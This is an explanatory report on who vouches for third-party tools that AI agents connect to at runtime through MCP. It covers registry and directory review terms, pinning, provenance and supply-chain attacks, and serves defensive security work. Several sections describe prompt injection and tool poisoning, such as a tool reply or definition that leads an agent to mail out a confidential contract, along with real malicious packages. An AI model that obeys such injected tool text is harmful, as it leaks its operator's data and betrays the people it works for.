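# Who vouches for safety when AI agents assemble third-party tools at runtime

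## How an agent comes to use a stranger's tool

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. The model by itself only produces text, so it acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that read a file, look up a price or send a message. Many of these tools come from companies the agent's owner has never dealt with, and an agent can find and start using one during a task. Vouching for the agent and its tools means giving someone a reason to rely on them, such as evidence of who wrote a tool, a review of its code, a certificate or a promise to pay for damage. Engineers and regulators developed most of these methods for products whose parts somebody chose and assembled beforehand, but an agent may assemble its parts during a task.

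Suppose a firm has signed a contract worth 400,000 US dollars with a supplier who keeps accounts in euros. An employee asks the firm's agent to convert the contract value and mail the figure to the supplier. The agent starts with two tools. D reads the firm's confidential documents, including the contract, and M can only send mail. Neither converts currencies, so the agent finds a third tool, R, which returns exchange rates and accepts only a currency pair and a date. Adding R to D and M can open a route for a leak, even though R seems the least worrying of the three because no document ever goes into it.

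### From one protocol to plugin directories

Until late 2024, a developer who wanted to connect a model to a new data source usually had to write the connection by hand. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave this as its reason for publishing an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). With MCP, a developer writes one program, called a tool server, which offers tools over a network or on the user's own machine. Any host can then use that server. A host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat assistant or a coding program.

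In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with the company Block and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public tool servers at the time. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million in the same month a year before. Download counts include automated builds that fetch the same library repeatedly, so they are a poor measure of how many people use agents. Tool calls measure use more directly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' MCP calls in August 2026 ran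 at 98 times the January level, though the foundation did not give the totals.

Two kinds of tool list developed alongside the protocol. A registry is an open list in which almost anyone can publish. MCP's maintainers opened a preview of an official registry in September 2025. A directory belongs to a host's maker, who applies some review before or after listing. OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers on 17 December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). According to the software vendor Alpic, OpenAI merged those apps with the add-ons for Codex, its coding agent, into a single directory of plugins in July 2026. A plugin is a package that adds tool servers, written instructions for the agent, or both. A newly listed tool can have a very large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

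### One call, step by step

The host first has to find R. The official registry stores metadata rather than code, and it answers automated queries from hosts and from other lists. The Model Context Protocol project says this metadata includes each server's unique name and standard installation details. *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025) reported that the registry was meant to let agents find and install servers dynamically. The large consumer products give agents a little less freedom. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that a suggested plugin can appear during a conversation, and once a person installs it, ChatGPT uses it automatically whenever it seems relevant. So "found at runtime" can mean anything from an agent installing a tool unaided to an employee clicking a button halfway through a task.

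Next the host asks R's server what it offers. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host sends a request named `tools/list`, and the server replies with a tool definition for each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and the format of the inputs. R's definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_rate",
  "description": "Get the exchange rate for a currency pair on a date",
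  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pair": { "type": "string" },
      "date": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["pair", "date"]
  }
}
```

The host gives the model this text, along with the definitions of D and M and the employee's request. The model selects tools based largely on their descriptions, so the wording R's developer chooses influences how often agents use R.

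The agent reads the contract through D. The model then produces a call to `get_rate` with the currency pair USD/EUR and a date, and the host passes it on as a `tools/call` request. R's server runs the call on a machine the firm does not control and returns text such as "1 USD = 0.90 EUR". The model reads that text, calculates the amount as 360,000 euros and calls M to send the mail.

R can change from one day to the next. The protocol lets a server change its list of tools over time, and OpenAI tells plugin developers that after it publishes a plugin, it automatically picks up changes to the tool server.

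### When a stranger's text works as an instruction

In that sequence, the model twice received text that R's developer controls, first in the definition and then in the result. Both reach the model in the same stream as the employee's request. Model makers train their models to distinguish requests from information, but the training is imperfect.

Prompt injection works because of this. It is text in a tool's output or in a document that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, R could return a rate followed by an instruction to copy in a second address, and the agent could follow it. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool definition. The model reads definitions before it picks a tool, so a poisoned definition for R can influence what the agent does with D or M even if the agent never calls R.

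In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the client, the component inside a host that talks to one server, typically passes a tool's definition to the model without checking it. Five of the seven major products they tested made no static check, meaning that they did not examine the text for hidden instructions before the model saw it. The sample is small and vendors update these products often, but the gap also reflects the protocol, which does not require any such check.

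Skills make the line harder to draw. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent loads and follows. OpenAI's *Skills* describes how the model at first sees only the skill's name and description, then loads the full instructions when a request matches. A model should not obey a prompt injection at all, but it is meant to obey a skill, so the skill's safety depends on who wrote it. Since November 2026, a tool server has been able to deliver skills to Claude along with its tools, a feature still in public beta. According to Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), the user installs nothing separately, and the skills update when the server does. A firm that connects its agent to a server for exchange rates may therefore also give the agent instructions written by the server's developer.

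### No engineer, no build

Ordinary software also runs on strangers' code, but an engineer picks each library, fixes its version, writes the lines that call it, tests the whole build and ships that same build to customers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) compares conventional programs with MCP hosts. Explicit calls in a conventional program's code determine which library functions run and when, while in an MCP host the model decides by default. MCP hosts also have no counterpart to package managers, which enforce one way of declaring the libraries a conventional program depends on.

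Asking a person to approve each call would return some of the choice to people. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub and found that 90.8% logged at least part of what the tools did, but only 37.2% paused for approval before running one. One chat program, NextChat, sent the model's request to the tool without asking the user and only logged it. Another, ChatMCP, showed a dialogue box that closed only when the user allowed or cancelled the call. The sample excludes closed products such as ChatGPT, which has its own approval settings, so the approval figure does not describe what most users encounter. Approval is also limited because it covers one call at a time. An employee who approves the call to R sees a harmless currency pair and date, which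 don't show what R's reply might lead the agent to do with D and M.

Testing every combination in advance is not practical either. The *Codex Tool Reference* (2026), an inventory of a single Codex session on 31 August 2026, lists 44 skills and 232 tools, including 89 for GitHub, 21 for Gmail, nine for the property site Zillow and four for managing plugins. The tools form 26,796 different pairs, not counting longer sequences or the text that might pass through them, and a colleague with other plugins would have a different set. In a post on labels for tools, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers (2026) treat risk as a property of the session rather than of any one server, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warned more broadly that agentic systems, especially those with MCP, bring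 risks that established cyber defences do not adequately address.

### The parties

Seven parties have a stake in the mail to the supplier, and each controls something different.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The company that trained the agent's model | How well the model resists instructions hidden in text |
| Host maker | The company behind the assistant | Which definitions reach the model, and when a person must approve a call |
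| Tool developer | The separate makers of D, M and R | The wording of a definition, the code behind it, and any later change |
| Registry or directory | The list where the host found R | Who may publish, and which listings stay up |
| Operator | The firm | Whether the agent may use D and M at all, and whether it may add tools |
| User | The employee | The request, and the answer to any approval prompt |
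| Affected outsider | The supplier, and anyone whom the documents mention | Nothing |

One company often fills several of these roles. OpenAI makes the model, the host and the directory when someone uses a plugin in ChatGPT, and a person who runs an agent at home is both operator and user. The roles are still worth distinguishing because the knowledge needed to judge the combination is spread among them. R's developer does not know that D exists. The firm chose D and M, perhaps with care, before R was involved. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, the host manages connections, permissions and consent, so the host program has the full list of tools at the moment of the call, but the people who built it have never seen that list. TechInformed reports that, according to the protocol's specification, MCP cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety and leaves them to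 whoever builds the hosts and servers.

### Five claims

People who call R "safe" may be making any of five claims:

1. The company named in the listing did publish R.
2. R is unchanged since somebody examined it.
3. R behaves as its description promises, returning correct rates and doing nothing else.
4. The combination is safe: D, M and R, under this model and with this firm's permissions, will not cause serious harm.
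5. Someone will pay if it does.

Evidence about R's publisher, its changes or its behaviour is rarely evidence about the other two. The official registry makes a developer prove control of an internet domain before publishing under that domain's name, which helps establish only who published R. A criminal can register a domain, publish a harmful tool under it and never change the code. It is harder to tell whether R has changed when it runs on its developer's machine, because the firm can compare today's definition with last month's but cannot see the code. The developer also writes the description of what R does, and the MCP specification tells hosts to distrust even the optional labels describing a tool's behaviour unless they trust the server that supplied them. A directory's review can add some evidence about behaviour, within limits. OpenAI's "Verified" badge marks plugins that the company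 has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness, but OpenAI warns organisations that the badge does not replace their own privacy, security or vendor review.

Good behaviour by the parts is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the combination to be safe. Even if R's developer is honest, R could pass on hostile text that someone has planted in its source of rates. A malicious R, on the other hand, might do little damage if the firm has ensured that an agent that reads R's output cannot reach the documents. The claim the firm most needs is therefore that the combination is safe, and no developer or directory can make that claim by looking at R alone.

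The promise to pay differs because it concerns money rather than the tool. For a high enough premium, an insurer could offer it while knowing little about R's code, and the firm might reasonably prefer that to a detailed review from a reviewer who accepts no liability. It would do less for the supplier, or for anyone else who appears in the firm's documents, unless it also covered them.

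## What registries, directories and developers promise

A firm can start with the published terms of registries and directories to find out which of the five claims it can already rely on. Most are short and fairly plain, but they commit the registries and directories to less than a buyer might expect from words such as "official" and "verified".

### The official registry checks names

The official MCP registry's one firm check is on server names, and it never inspects a server's code. A developer must either log in with a GitHub account or prove control of an internet domain, by adding a record to the domain's settings or placing a file on its website. The registry then accepts only server names that begin with that account or domain. According to Model Context Protocol, only the owners of a company's GitHub organisation, not its ordinary members, can publish under the company's name.

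Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and PyPI, which store downloadable code, and to the downstream lists that copy the registry's entries. Neither is likely to see R's code, because R runs on its developer's machine. npm has no package to scan, and a downstream list can only read R's definition and try a few calls. In May 2025, Socket quoted Tadas Antanavicius, one of the registry's maintainers, as saying that code scanning and countermeasures against tool poisoning would wait until after the first version. Neither measure is among the active work items in Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, dated April 2026, and the registry is still in preview.

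The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work at all, but not buggy servers or those with security vulnerabilities. Model Context Protocol advises users of the data to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A removed server's metadata normally stays readable with the status "deleted", so people who maintain downstream lists have to check for that status and act on it.

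The registry's terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025) offer everything "as is", with no guarantee of accuracy or safety, and recommend that users evaluate each server before relying on it. Developers agree not to share malware, even for research, or falsely imply that another company endorses their server. They also agree not to submit misleading data, but this ban applies only if they intend to mislead. The terms don't require developers to fix vulnerabilities or tell users about them.

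### OpenAI reviews a definition, but the server stays live

OpenAI requires more before it lists a plugin in its directory. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must verify their identity as an individual or a business, and OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified name. The developer then supplies the tool server's address, and OpenAI imports and stores the server's tool definitions and annotations (labels such as "read-only" or "destructive").

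The developer also submits test prompts with expected responses. Common grounds for rejection include failed test cases, annotations that don't match what a tool does, and replies containing personal data that the developer's privacy policy does not mention. OpenAI therefore considers how a tool behaves as well as how it is described, at least at the time of review and on cases the developer chose. It says only that it "may" carry out automated scans or manual reviews, without committing to any particular depth.

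After publication, OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions again and compares them with the stored ones. It drops a deleted tool as soon as a scan detects the deletion, and it withholds a new tool from users until it passes automated checks. If a developer has rewritten a definition, the old one stays in use until the new one passes. This gives some protection against tool poisoning, because R's developer cannot win approval with a harmless description and then swap in a hostile one without facing another check.

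OpenAI stores only the definition, and every call goes to the developer's live server. A developer can change the server's code or the text it returns without a new scan or submission, as long as the change fits the published definition. OpenAI states that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them.

Even an honest developer can cause trouble this way. Suppose R returns a bare number, which for USD/EUR has always meant euros per dollar, 0.90. The developer switches to dollars per euro, about 1.11, and rewrites the description to match. The new code takes effect at once, but the new description has to pass OpenAI's checks first. Until it does, the agent goes by the old description, multiplies 400,000 by 1.11 and mails the supplier a figure of 444,000 euros instead of 360,000. OpenAI sensibly tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the live definition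 during the wait and to roll back any change that breaks compatibility, but this relies on developers following the advice.

A dishonest developer could leave R's definition unchanged, including its name, description and two input fields, but make R start adding an instruction to its replies. Later comparisons of the definition would find no difference, so someone would have to examine the replies to detect the change.

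Skills inside an OpenAI plugin are more stable because developers must submit a new version for review to change them. OpenAI is stricter here than Anthropic, whose beta feature lets skills update with the server.

### Rules against steering the model

Developers have a reason to write descriptions that get their own tools picked. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid them from using any text the model reads to manipulate how it selects or uses other plugins. For example, R's description could not tell the model to prefer R to a rival, or to call R for requests unrelated to exchange rates. OpenAI gives `pick_me` and `best` as examples of tool names to avoid.

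Each tool must also work independently. A plugin may not instruct the model to call another plugin to finish its job, so the developer must build any dependencies into the plugin itself. Developers may not offer a catch-all tool that carries out operations OpenAI had no chance to review separately.

These rules serve fair competition among developers, but they also come closer than anything else in the published terms to addressing whether tools are safe in combination. If R's definition included an instruction for the model to fetch the contract through D and pass its text along, OpenAI could reject R for that alone. OpenAI also bans using definitions to seek secrets, direct unauthorised data transfers or conceal what a tool does, including through encoded instructions.

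These rules govern what R's developer writes and builds, but they don't cover what happens when compliant plugins are used together. If R passes on a planted instruction, the contract can leak even though R, D and M all follow every rule.

### Anthropic's labels and the developer's indemnity

Anthropic labels connectors, the tool servers that people link to Claude, by how closely it has examined them. A Custom connector is one that the user added and Anthropic has not reviewed. A Community connector comes from an outside developer and has passed a screening but not an in-depth review, and Claude reminds the user of this before they connect it. A Verified connector met Anthropic's directory policy when it was reviewed, and reviewers ran a functional test of each of its tools. But Anthropic writes that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform", and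 that the developer can change the tools after the review.

Developers cannot apply for the Verified label. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and lists it as Community by default. An automatic assessment then selects listings that look highly useful to Claude's users for closer review. Selecting by usefulness protects the most people per hour of review if a few connectors account for most use. It does less for a firm with unusual needs. A niche connector to a payroll system could stay at Community indefinitely, and that label restricts only some features, such as embedded web pages. Once the firm connects it, its tools have the same access as those of any other connector with the same permissions.

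Under Anthropic's directory terms, the developer warrants to Anthropic that its software complies with the law and with directory policy, and that the information it gives is accurate and up to date. It must set up a way to receive vulnerability reports and investigate them with reasonable care. It also agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from any claim related to the software or to users' interactions with it. Anthropic may test the software at any time but accepts no obligation to monitor it.

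If the supplier sued Anthropic over a leak involving R, that indemnity would require R's developer to cover the cost, as far as it had the money, but it would give the firm nothing if the supplier sued the firm instead. Read literally, the clause also covers harm that arises only because somebody used R alongside D and M. R's developer might then owe money for a combination it had never heard of, though courts might not enforce the clause that far.

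A firm can also bypass the directories and give the host a server's address directly. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that OpenAI does not vet or certify these custom apps. OpenAI does apply some protections that need no prior review, such as blocking known malicious domains and moderating tool calls. It also designs operations that write or send data to require the user's confirmation. It still advises organisations not to connect a custom server unless they know and fully trust the application behind it.

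### How much review to expect

The maintainers of the open registry have a reasonable defence of their light oversight. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the registry as a shared source of information from which others would build their own lists, including public marketplaces and private catalogues for firms with strict security rules. A bank may refuse a server with a vulnerability that a hobbyist can ignore on an isolated machine, but a central reviewer would have to give both the same answer. The maintainers also intend hosts to use these downstream lists rather than the registry itself. Their charter rules out ranking servers on anyone's behalf, which helps a project with backers as large as Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft look neutral.

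Reviewing servers would also take a lot of labor. The registry's working group has four current members and meets for half an hour a week. If a careful review took one working day per server, one reviewer would need about 40 years to cover the 10,000 active public servers that Anthropic reported in December 2025, and any developer could change a server the day after its review. Automated scanning would take far less labor, so the labor required is a better reason for omitting human review than for omitting review altogether.

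Some downstream lists go further. Docker (2025), which makes software for packaging and isolating programs, ties every tool server it builds for its catalogue to one commit, an exact saved state of the source code. This method requires the source code, which R's developer may not want to hand over. Stacklok, a software company, scores the servers in its ToolHive registry against published criteria and regularly repeats the automated checks. One of its employees co-leads the open registry's working group.

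The main objection to light review is that each party passes the work to the next. The registry relies on package registries and downstream lists, Anthropic advises people to connect only to developers they trust, and OpenAI tells organisations to do their own checks. A firm often consults a directory precisely because it doesn't know the developer, so Anthropic's advice doesn't help it decide. The registry's recommendation to evaluate each server also assumes that someone has time to do it. When an agent adds R halfway through a task, R may go unevaluated unless the firm drew up a list of permitted tools beforehand.

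Light review seems defensible for an open registry, as long as no host treats a listing as approval. It is harder to defend for a directory whose owner also suggests plugins to users during a conversation. OpenAI makes plugins eligible for such suggestions based on their usefulness and user satisfaction, and when it suggests one, it influences the user's choice.

### What nobody promises

The table sets the published terms against the five claims.

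| Party | Who published it | Unchanged since review | Behaves as described | Safe in combination | Someone pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Checks control of a GitHub account or domain | Fixes each version's metadata, not the code | No guarantee | Nothing | Nothing |
| OpenAI's directory | Verifies a person or business | Rechecks definitions, not the code | Rejects plugins that fail test cases | Bans steering of other plugins | No payment to users in its review rules |
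| Anthropic's directory | Requires accurate information from the developer | Warns that tools can change | Tests each tool, for Verified only; no guarantee | Nothing | Nothing for users in its directory terms |
| Tool developer | Gives its name or account | Remains free to change the server | Must describe tools accurately, under OpenAI's rules | Nothing | Indemnifies Anthropic |

The entries are fullest on the left, where a computer can do most of the checking. A registry can test control of a domain in seconds, and comparing two definitions is almost as easy. The fixed metadata in the registry's row offers only modest assurance. According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer cannot alter a version's metadata after publishing it, but for a remote server like R that metadata mainly records an address, and the developer can change what runs there at any time.

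The only definite promise to pay is the one the developer makes to Anthropic. Neither the firm nor the supplier could use it to recover a loss.

The table's only entry under safety in combination is OpenAI's ban on steering, which covers how one plugin behaves towards others. Nobody promises that D, M and R will be safe together, and it would be unfair to call this careless, because none of these parties sees all three together.

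Unlike an agent that adds R during a task, a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT configured in advance, has a builder who chose its parts. According to OpenAI, the builder is responsible for ensuring that any outside service in the GPT complies with OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025). This duty falls well short of a promise of safety, but it gives one identifiable person a reason to look at the parts before anyone uses them.

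## Confirming who published a tool and that it has not changed

The firm can test two of the five claims largely by itself: that the company named in the listing published R, and that R has not changed since somebody examined it. For each test, the firm compares what it receives today with something it already trusts, such as a company's web domain or a copy from last week. Software can do most of this comparison, so a host could run the tests during a task.

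The value of these tests depends on where R runs. So far R has run on its developer's machine, but a firm can download many tool servers and run them itself. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found downloadable packages in 73.1% of the official registry's version records and remote addresses in 35.9%. Suppose R is also available as a package on npm.

### The checks in order

The host starts with R's name, which the official registry ties to a GitHub account or an internet domain. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that 71.8% of names were tied to GitHub accounts. If R is listed as coming from a well-known bank, the host can check that the listing is under the domain the bank uses for its own website. This catches an impostor who copied the bank's description, but not one who registered a domain that differs by a letter, unless somebody compares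 the two domains carefully. Checking the name also helps little with a developer the firm has never heard of, since anyone can open a GitHub account.

A publisher computes a digital signature from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of who built a piece of software, from what source and how. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, an attestation links a file to a source repository, a build workflow (the script that builds and publishes the package) and the exact commit (PyPI, 2024).

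The host should check that R's attestation comes from the repository it expects, because an attacker can produce a valid attestation from their own repository. Someone who stole the developer's npm password could upload a fake R from a laptop, but could not get an attestation from the developer's repository with the password alone. This check does not detect malicious code that was already in the repository when the build started.

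The firm then pins R, accepting only one exact version. It computes a cryptographic hash of the package, a short string that in practice no other file shares, and refuses any package with a different hash. It also has to pin the libraries that R downloads, and it records R's network address and a hash of the tool definition. For a remote server, the firm can pin only the address and the definition, because it has no copy of the code.

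Hashing a definition requires a fixed format, or a stray space will look like a change. Bharti made this mistake when checking a scanner's records against the registry, and 34 of 781 apparent changes turned out to be differences in whitespace.

At each connection, the host requests the tool definition again, hashes it and compares the result with the recorded hash. It has to repeat the comparison whenever it receives a new definition during a session. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes servers that show a harmless definition on connecting and change it before the first call. The comparison would also have prevented the wrong figure of 444,000 euros, because the rewritten description would have changed the hash and stopped the host. The comparison cannot detect a hostile instruction in R's replies.

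When a tool has changed, the host should show a person the old and new text and wait for a decision. If the tool is a local package, the agent can keep using the old version in the meantime. If the tool is remote, the old version isn't available, so the agent must accept the change or do without the tool.

These comparisons need a starting point. Under the usual approach, trust on first use, the host accepts whatever it receives the first time and checks only for later changes. If R's definition is already poisoned, the host pins the poisoned text. An agent that finds R halfway through a task has no earlier version to compare it with, unless the firm or somebody it trusts has already recorded R.

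### A mail tool that turned hostile in an update

The best-known hostile tool server, postmark-mcp, did the same job as M. Developers used the npm package to let AI assistants send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service. Koi, the security company that discovered it, reports that the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malware, added its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

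The number of victims is uncertain. Koi, which sells a product that blocks such packages, reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were using the package. ThaiCERT gives 1,643 downloads in total.

The name check would have helped most. The developer had copied code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had not published its tool server on npm before the incident, so a customer who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would not have found it. Provenance would have helped only a customer who knew which repository to expect. According to Koi, the developer used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, so an attestation pointing to his account might even have reassured people.

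A firm that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept a clean copy until it chose to update. Comparing tool definitions would probably have found nothing, since by Koi's account the blind copy was the only change in 1.0.16. If the developer had run the tool on his own server, he could have added the blind copy without releasing a new version, and Koi would have had no package to inspect.

### How often registry entries change

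Pinning is practical only if tools change rarely enough for someone to review each change. In August 2026, Kraishan collected the whole official registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Most of these servers had simply rewritten a description.

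The 51.1% comes to 4,547 servers, or about 21% of the registry, because most servers had published only one version.

A more worrying group of 370 servers, 4.2% of those with several versions, had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations and does not claim any was malicious. But neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server. Kraishan therefore advises hosts to pin the address and ask for consent again when it changes. Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding, although manual checks confirmed only 56% of the scanner's findings.

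Bharti followed the same registry for 89 days up to 28 July 2026 and found that 75.2% of server entries never changed. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% had a change to their description. Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner of tool servers, and therefore has an interest in showing that checks go out of date. However, most of the results go against that interest, and Bharti has released the data.

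At these rates, a firm that uses 20 servers would see two or three changed entries a month, few enough for one person to read easily, and usually no changed description. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry as soon as its hash changes and periodically checking the whole registry. Rechecking just the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. Servers change roughly three to five times as often in their first week as in their tenth, so a firm can avoid many prompts to recheck by waiting for a new tool's changes to slow before adopting it.

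Both studies measure registry entries, whose descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and neither observes the definitions that live servers send to models. The registry doesn't version tool definitions, and Kraishan found none in the 72,606 records. R's definition could change every day while its registry entry stayed the same, and the firm could not look up last month's text in the registry. It would have to rely on its own record or someone else's.

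### What npm and PyPI learned from attacks

Package registries faced hostile publishers long before the MCP registry existed. The simplest attack is name squatting, in which someone publishes under a name that users will mistake for another, as with postmark-mcp. PyPI now automatically flags suspiciously similar names when someone creates a project.

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account gets around such checks by publishing under the genuine name. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, on 31 March 2026.

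Attackers have since automated the spread from one account to the next. PyPI (2025) warned of Shai-Hulud, malware on npm that stole credentials and used them to spread. A similar worm appeared on 4 August 2026 in keyv, a popular storage library. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reports that the worm looked for npm tokens on each infected machine, listed the packages each token could change, inserted itself into their latest versions, and published them with the next version number. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) cites one security company that verified 79 infected package names and another that reported at least 868. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the worm also planted files that run it when a developer or an AI coding agent opens an infected repository.

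The registries responded mainly by reducing the need for tokens that someone can steal. Under trusted publishing, a project registers one build workflow, and the registry accepts uploads from that workflow with a short-lived credential. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) points out that this credential also gives the registry reliable information about where a package came from. npm introduced signed provenance in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). The signatures go into a public log, where a project can spot any it did not make. PyPI also verifies attestations on upload, because publishers using an older system had attached many signatures that nobody could verify.

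Estimates of adoption vary widely depending on what is counted. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest releases in npm, PyPI and two other registries and found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages. PyPI (2025) reports attestations on 17% of uploads in 2025, a measure that gives more weight to projects that upload often. Among npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of a random selection. A firm therefore has about an even chance of finding provenance for a popular, well-maintained package, but will usually find none for an obscure tool. Adoption is lower still in MCP, where Kraishan describes signing and provenance as largely absent.

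### Malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, had adopted all of these measures. Endor Labs reports that TanStack's maintainers used two-factor logins, trusted publishing and signed provenance on every release. On 11 May 2026 an attacker still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, all with valid provenance. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes.

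SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, explains how this happened. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from outside, and a badly configured workflow ran the changed code with the project's privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow later reused. When the release workflow started, the planted code read the publishing credential from the machine's memory and uploaded the packages. The provenance listed the correct repository and workflow because the attack took place inside them.

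SLSA's build levels describe how well a build service resists tampering. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one cannot tamper with another's cache or reach the signing key. Several reports credited the TanStack packages with Level 3, but according to the SLSA project, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a true Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache.

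Isolation does not help when the malicious code is in the source. On 1 June 2026, an attacker with a Red Hat employee's GitHub account bypassed code review and published at least 32 infected packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, a security research group. The first infected version of keyv also had genuine provenance, because the project's own workflow had built it from a malicious commit. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers. If someone took over the GitHub account of R's developer, the next version of R could have the right name and repository and a valid attestation. SLSA suggests that users also demand signed evidence of how each change entered the source, including whether anyone reviewed it.

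A sceptical user could instead rebuild a package from its source and compare the result with the published file. This would expose tampering during the build, but not malicious code already in the source. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program to do this and tried it on 34,005 packages. For npm packages without attestations, it completed a rebuild 50.9% of the time, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched, ignoring differences that do not affect what the code does. The overall match rate was therefore about 27%. Most of the mismatches they examined had innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Outsiders also cannot rebuild R if its developer keeps the source private.

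### Waiting a day

Waiting before installing a new release is an easier precaution. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. A rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of them, since most were offline within hours. But the rule also delays urgent security fixes, and it depends on scanners or users who install sooner to find the bad release first.

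pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, offers another rule: it can refuse a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. This would have flagged 17 of the 41, including all five that the one-day wait would have let through, although Santos-Grueiro had to infer that some of those five lacked provenance. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 cases the cause was a single legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The one-day wait is therefore the better choice for a firm that wants only one of the two.

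Pinning the signer's identity can cause even more false alarms, because the signing certificate usually includes the branch or release tag, which may change with every version. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity, 75.8% of npm and PyPI packages with at least two signed releases raised an alert. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced this to 13.9%.

None of this transfers well to a remote R, where the firm can hold back a new definition but not new code.

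### Admitting only attested servers

Metere, whose company Enclawed distributes agent software, proposes a common procedure for deciding which servers a host should trust. A server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address. The document contains the server's identity, its version and the most sensitive class of data the server may handle, and can list the addresses at which the document is valid. Before the first call, the host checks that the signature is valid, that the signing key is on the host's own list of trusted keys, and that the key's owner is authorized to approve servers for that class of data.

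Even after a server is admitted, the host allows the agent to call only the tools on a permitted list for that server. In Metere's main example, an agent may search Gmail and draft messages, but the host blocks a request to delete everything before it reaches the network. The host also logs its decisions in a form that reveals later tampering.

In a test of the tool list, a language model invented 27,025 distinct tool names to try to bypass it, and the host refused every one. The host compares each name with a fixed list, so it should refuse any name not on the list, however capable the model is. The test is mainly evidence that the software has no obvious bugs.

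The signed document doesn't cover the tool definitions or the code, so R's developer could change both without invalidating the signature. Metere also leaves for future work a way to withdraw a single signed document. A firm that lost confidence in R could remove R's entry from its own host, but other firms that trust the same signer would have to find out for themselves.

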